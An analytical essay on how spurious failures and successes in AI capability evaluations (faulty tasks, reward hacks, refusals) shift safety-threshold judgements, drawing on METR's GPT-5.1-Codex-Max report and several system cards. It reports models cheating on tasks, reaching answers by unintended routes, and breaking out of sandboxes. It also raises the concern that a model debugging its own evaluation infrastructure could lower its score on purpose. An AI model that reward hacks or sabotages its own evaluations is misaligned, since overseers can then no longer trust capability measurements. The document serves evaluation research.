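| Treatment | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, reward hacks counted as failures | 2h 42m | 1h 15m to 5h 50m |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3h 28m | |
| Reward hacks counted as successes | about 3h 50m | |
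| Both changes | about 5h 15m | 2h to 17.4h |

Removing the faulty tasks raised the estimate by a small amount compared with the width of the original interval. METR expected that removing other spurious failures would raise it somewhat further. But METR called this procedure highly biased because it had looked for faults only in failed runs.

Removing the same seven tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%. METR took this as a sign that it wasn't underestimating the new model relative to GPT-5. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't help in judging either model against a fixed threshold. If faulty tasks make both models look weaker than they are, both are closer to a dangerous level than their scores indicate.

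The reward hacks had a larger effect than the faulty tasks. A monitor based on GPT-5 checked 385 runs and flagged 27, and METR's staff confirmed that 14 of these were cheating. Counting those 14 runs, about 4% of the total, as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of the interval from 10 hours to 6. METR considered the 14 cases unambiguous, so the figures that count them as successes are best read as a check on how large the error could be.

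### How METR reached its 20-hour bound

METR's conclusion concerned models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months, so METR projected the horizon forward. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model 60 days before the release. For each future date it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR thought most reasonable projections of its data would stay below 20 hours, and it used that as its upper bound.

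METR didn't publish projections that started from the corrected horizons. One rough check is to assume that the figure of 13 hours 25 minutes would rise in proportion to the starting point.

| Starting horizon | Rough projection for April 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2h 42m (METR's estimate) | 13.4 hours |
| 3h 28m (faulty tasks removed) | 17 hours |
| 3h 50m (reward hacks counted as successes) | 19 hours |
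| 5h 15m (both) | 26 hours |

On this assumption, the projection reaches 20 hours if the starting horizon is about 4 hours. Removing the faulty tasks leaves the starting horizon below that level, and counting the reward hacks as successes leaves it just below. Making both changes raises it above that level.

Proportional scaling is fairly plausible for the faulty tasks because GPT-5's horizon rose by the same percentage, so the growth rate between the two models would stay the same. It is less reliable for the reward hacks because METR would have to count earlier models' hacks as successes too, which could make the trend steeper or flatter. The rough projection also ignores the wider interval after both changes, which could raise the upper bound further.

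### Whether the conclusion survives the corrections

METR argued that an agent with a 20-hour horizon would still be too weak to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive independently of humans, so a projection above 20 hours wouldn't show that the models were dangerous. Such an agent's 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long, so it would often fail at day-long tasks. Agents also tended to do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Some could complete hour-long programming tasks but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. A tenfold speed-up would also need almost full automation, since METR thought checking an agent's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it.

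METR doesn't give a horizon at which it would consider a model dangerous, so nobody can calculate exactly when its conclusion would change. The conclusion clearly holds after the faulty tasks are removed. It probably also holds with both changes together, since METR called even a horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes, which gives full credit for cheating, "far from concerning". But the argument would then depend more on METR's judgment about what a model with a horizon beyond 20 hours could do.

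METR also checked whether its tasks were hard enough to measure such a strong model. It calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical composite agent that matched the best real agent on each task. This was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was well below both figures, which suggests that faulty tasks weren't the main limit on its score. The composite is a generous standard because it uses the luckiest agent's result on each task and may include reward hacks. Even so, both figures are below 20 hours, so the suite might not have been able to measure a model that had reached that level, though it could show that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was far from it.

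Some of the other evidence didn't depend on the time-horizon estimate. METR gave the model two programming projects that METR thought would each take a person more than 20 hours, and scored the results by hand. The model failed all five attempts at each project, although one attempt made more progress than GPT-5 had. An early version of the model made three of the five attempts at each. The test was small, but it directly measured performance on tasks of the length in question.

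METR also tried two other scaffolds. Neither seemed to do better than its usual one, and OpenAI's Codex scaffold gave a horizon of less than an hour. OpenAI assured METR that it hadn't suppressed the relevant abilities and had shared any technique it knew would greatly improve performance. METR assumed this was true but didn't verify it. If it was false, the model's real abilities could be much greater than any correction to the existing runs would indicate.

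OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) summarizes METR's work, giving the estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes and the 20-hour bound but none of the corrected horizons. It mentions METR's checks and refers readers to the full report. Someone who read only the system card wouldn't learn that removing faulty tasks had raised the estimate.

### Refusals and missing tasks in OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI counted refusals as successes in some of its own tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These were mostly question-and-answer tests of biological knowledge, not agent tasks, but the correction works in the same way. On a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the model scored 77%, below the 80% scored by the experts' consensus answers, but it scored above 80% when refusals were counted as successes. On another test, about finding errors in laboratory procedures, it scored 40% with refusals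 counted as successes, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4%, the 80th percentile of expert scores.

Full credit for refusals may be too generous here. If the model had refused 6% of the questions in the first test, it would have needed to answer half of those correctly to reach 80%. In a third test, the model refused every question. Its raw score would be 0% and its count-as-success bound 100%, so the result can't be used to judge what the model knows.

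None of this changed the decision, because OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology, the level at which its safety policy (the Preparedness Framework) requires stronger safeguards. Repairing the refusals would have mattered more if OpenAI had argued that the model was below that level.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI argued that the model was below the High capability threshold. It ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, because of problems porting the infrastructure. Depending on the six missing tasks, an agent that completed 80% of the 34 could have a success rate on all 40 of anywhere from 68% to 83%.

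But the six missing tasks probably didn't affect the classification. OpenAI considers excellent results on three kinds of test necessary but not sufficient for High. The model also fell short of OpenAI's threshold on a set of professional hacking puzzles, and it failed the most sophisticated scenario in a test that simulates attacks on a whole network. A perfect score on the missing tasks wouldn't have changed either result.

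### What developers and institutes disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's change log for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card lists corrections to the model's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Anthropic made them after an improved detection system found more cases in which the model reached the answer by an unintended route. For the best single-agent configuration, it marked three more answers as wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent version, it blocked the leaked material and reran 11 questions. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

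These corrections are for spurious successes. If Anthropic had marked all 11 affected answers as wrong rather than rerunning the questions, the second score would have fallen by almost 0.9 percentage points instead of 0.24. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so the others may still include undetected spurious successes. The change log doesn't connect either correction with a safety threshold.

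Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations under time pressure, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post about the system card. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure its abilities. This is a particular problem for repair and rerun, because a model could deliberately lower its score by leaving faults in place or making a repair that introduced new ones. An evaluator might then mistake the resulting failures for real limits on the model's abilities.

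The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model hasn't reached CB-2, the threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. One reason is that it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. That argument works only if the weaknesses are real failures rather than spurious ones. The summary's discussion of these risks gives no success rates and doesn't mention excluded or repeated runs.

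Anthropic said more about possible spurious failures when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes its account of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. No team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic noted that the model overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant. It also noted significant operational problems that were "not necessarily attributable to model capability", which it linked to the product and its tools.

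METR's classification would probably count failures caused by faulty tools as spurious, and the model's mistakes about originality as real, since someone without expertise would struggle to tell whether a scientific idea was original. The passages Zvi quotes give no estimate of how much better the teams would have done with working tools. He agreed that the model shouldn't count as CB-2, but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what score would have changed its mind. Without that figure, an outsider couldn't tell whether the decision should change, even with a precise correction for the faulty tools.

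In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold, which is above High. It based this on several days of internal test results and the views of experts. By 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

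According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI later judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement but that GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Undetected spurious failures could make the judgment about Sol wrong, but not the one about Astra.

Google DeepMind has made such mistakes less serious by adding an earlier threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes new "tracked capability levels", which trigger an assessment and proportionate precautions before a model reaches a critical level. Because these levels are lower, a correction for spurious failures could more easily take a model past one. If the correction was too generous, the company would have started its precautions early, but those precautions are meant to be proportionate to the risk at that stage. The corrections would appear in reports on particular models, not in the framework.

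In their joint test of o1, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart adjusted their prompts and agent designs to deal with problems in how the model used tools, then reran the full set of evaluations and published the results from the adjusted version (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The UK institute and METR both tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), but the article doesn't explain how either handled failed runs.

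### Whether corrections matter more near a threshold or near saturation

When an evaluator compares a success rate directly with a fixed threshold, a correction can change the decision only if the threshold lies between the raw rate and the corrected one. How close the raw rate is to the threshold therefore matters more than whether it is near the top of the benchmark.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research, and Zvi disagreed. According to Zvi, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic had looked for a sustained twofold acceleration, and correcting an error of just over 5% could raise the estimate from 1.9 to 2. The estimate isn't a success rate, and it concerned a different internal model with similar abilities,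 so correcting failed runs wouldn't settle the dispute. But under METR's 2024 rule, a 95% interval from below 2 to 3 would require either more testing or treating the model as above the threshold.

When an agent completes almost every task in a benchmark, faulty tasks make up a larger share of its failures. For example, if 5 of 100 tasks are impossible because of faults, they account for 10% of the failures of an agent that fails 50 tasks, but half the failures of an agent that fails 10.

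| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 60 | 94 |
| Failures caused by faults | 5 of 40 | 5 of 6 |
| Success rate after exclusion | 63.2% | 98.9% |
| Failure rate before and after exclusion | 40% → 36.8% | 6% → 1.1% |

Excluding spurious failures adds only a few percentage points to either agent's success rate, but it reduces the stronger agent's failure rate by more than 80% and the weaker agent's by 8%. This matters if the danger depends on reliability, for example if an attack requires many successful steps in a row. If every step had the same success rate, an agent with a 94% rate would complete 20 steps in a row about 29% of the time, and an agent with a 98.9% rate about 80% of the time.

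Faults can also make a threshold impossible to reach. In this benchmark no agent can score above 95% without cheating, so a threshold of 96% would never trigger precautions, however capable the models became. If scores are far below the threshold, evaluators may not notice the problem until scores stop rising.

Faulty tasks also affect an agent's time horizon more when that horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Removing the same seven tasks raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 28% but the composite agent's by 56%. METR (2026) could not get a robust measurement for the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended so heavily on how cheating was treated.

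Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but 42.4% on another called ExploitGym. A score of 100% leaves no failures to correct, so an evaluator could only lower the ExploitBench score, by finding spurious successes. If a fifth of the ExploitGym failures were spurious, counting them as successes would raise that score by about 11.5 percentage points, to almost 54%.

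Comparing models also becomes harder. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often report the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings, and that small differences are hard to interpret when scores are crowded near the top. If one developer has removed faulty tasks and another hasn't, that alone could account for a gap of a few points.

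Developers respond to saturation by moving to harder tests. In 2025, OpenAI stopped concentrating on high-school and college-level hacking puzzles and kept the professional ones. A harder test leaves more room to measure improvement, but it also produces more failures, and evaluators must explain each one before counting it as evidence that a model is below a threshold.
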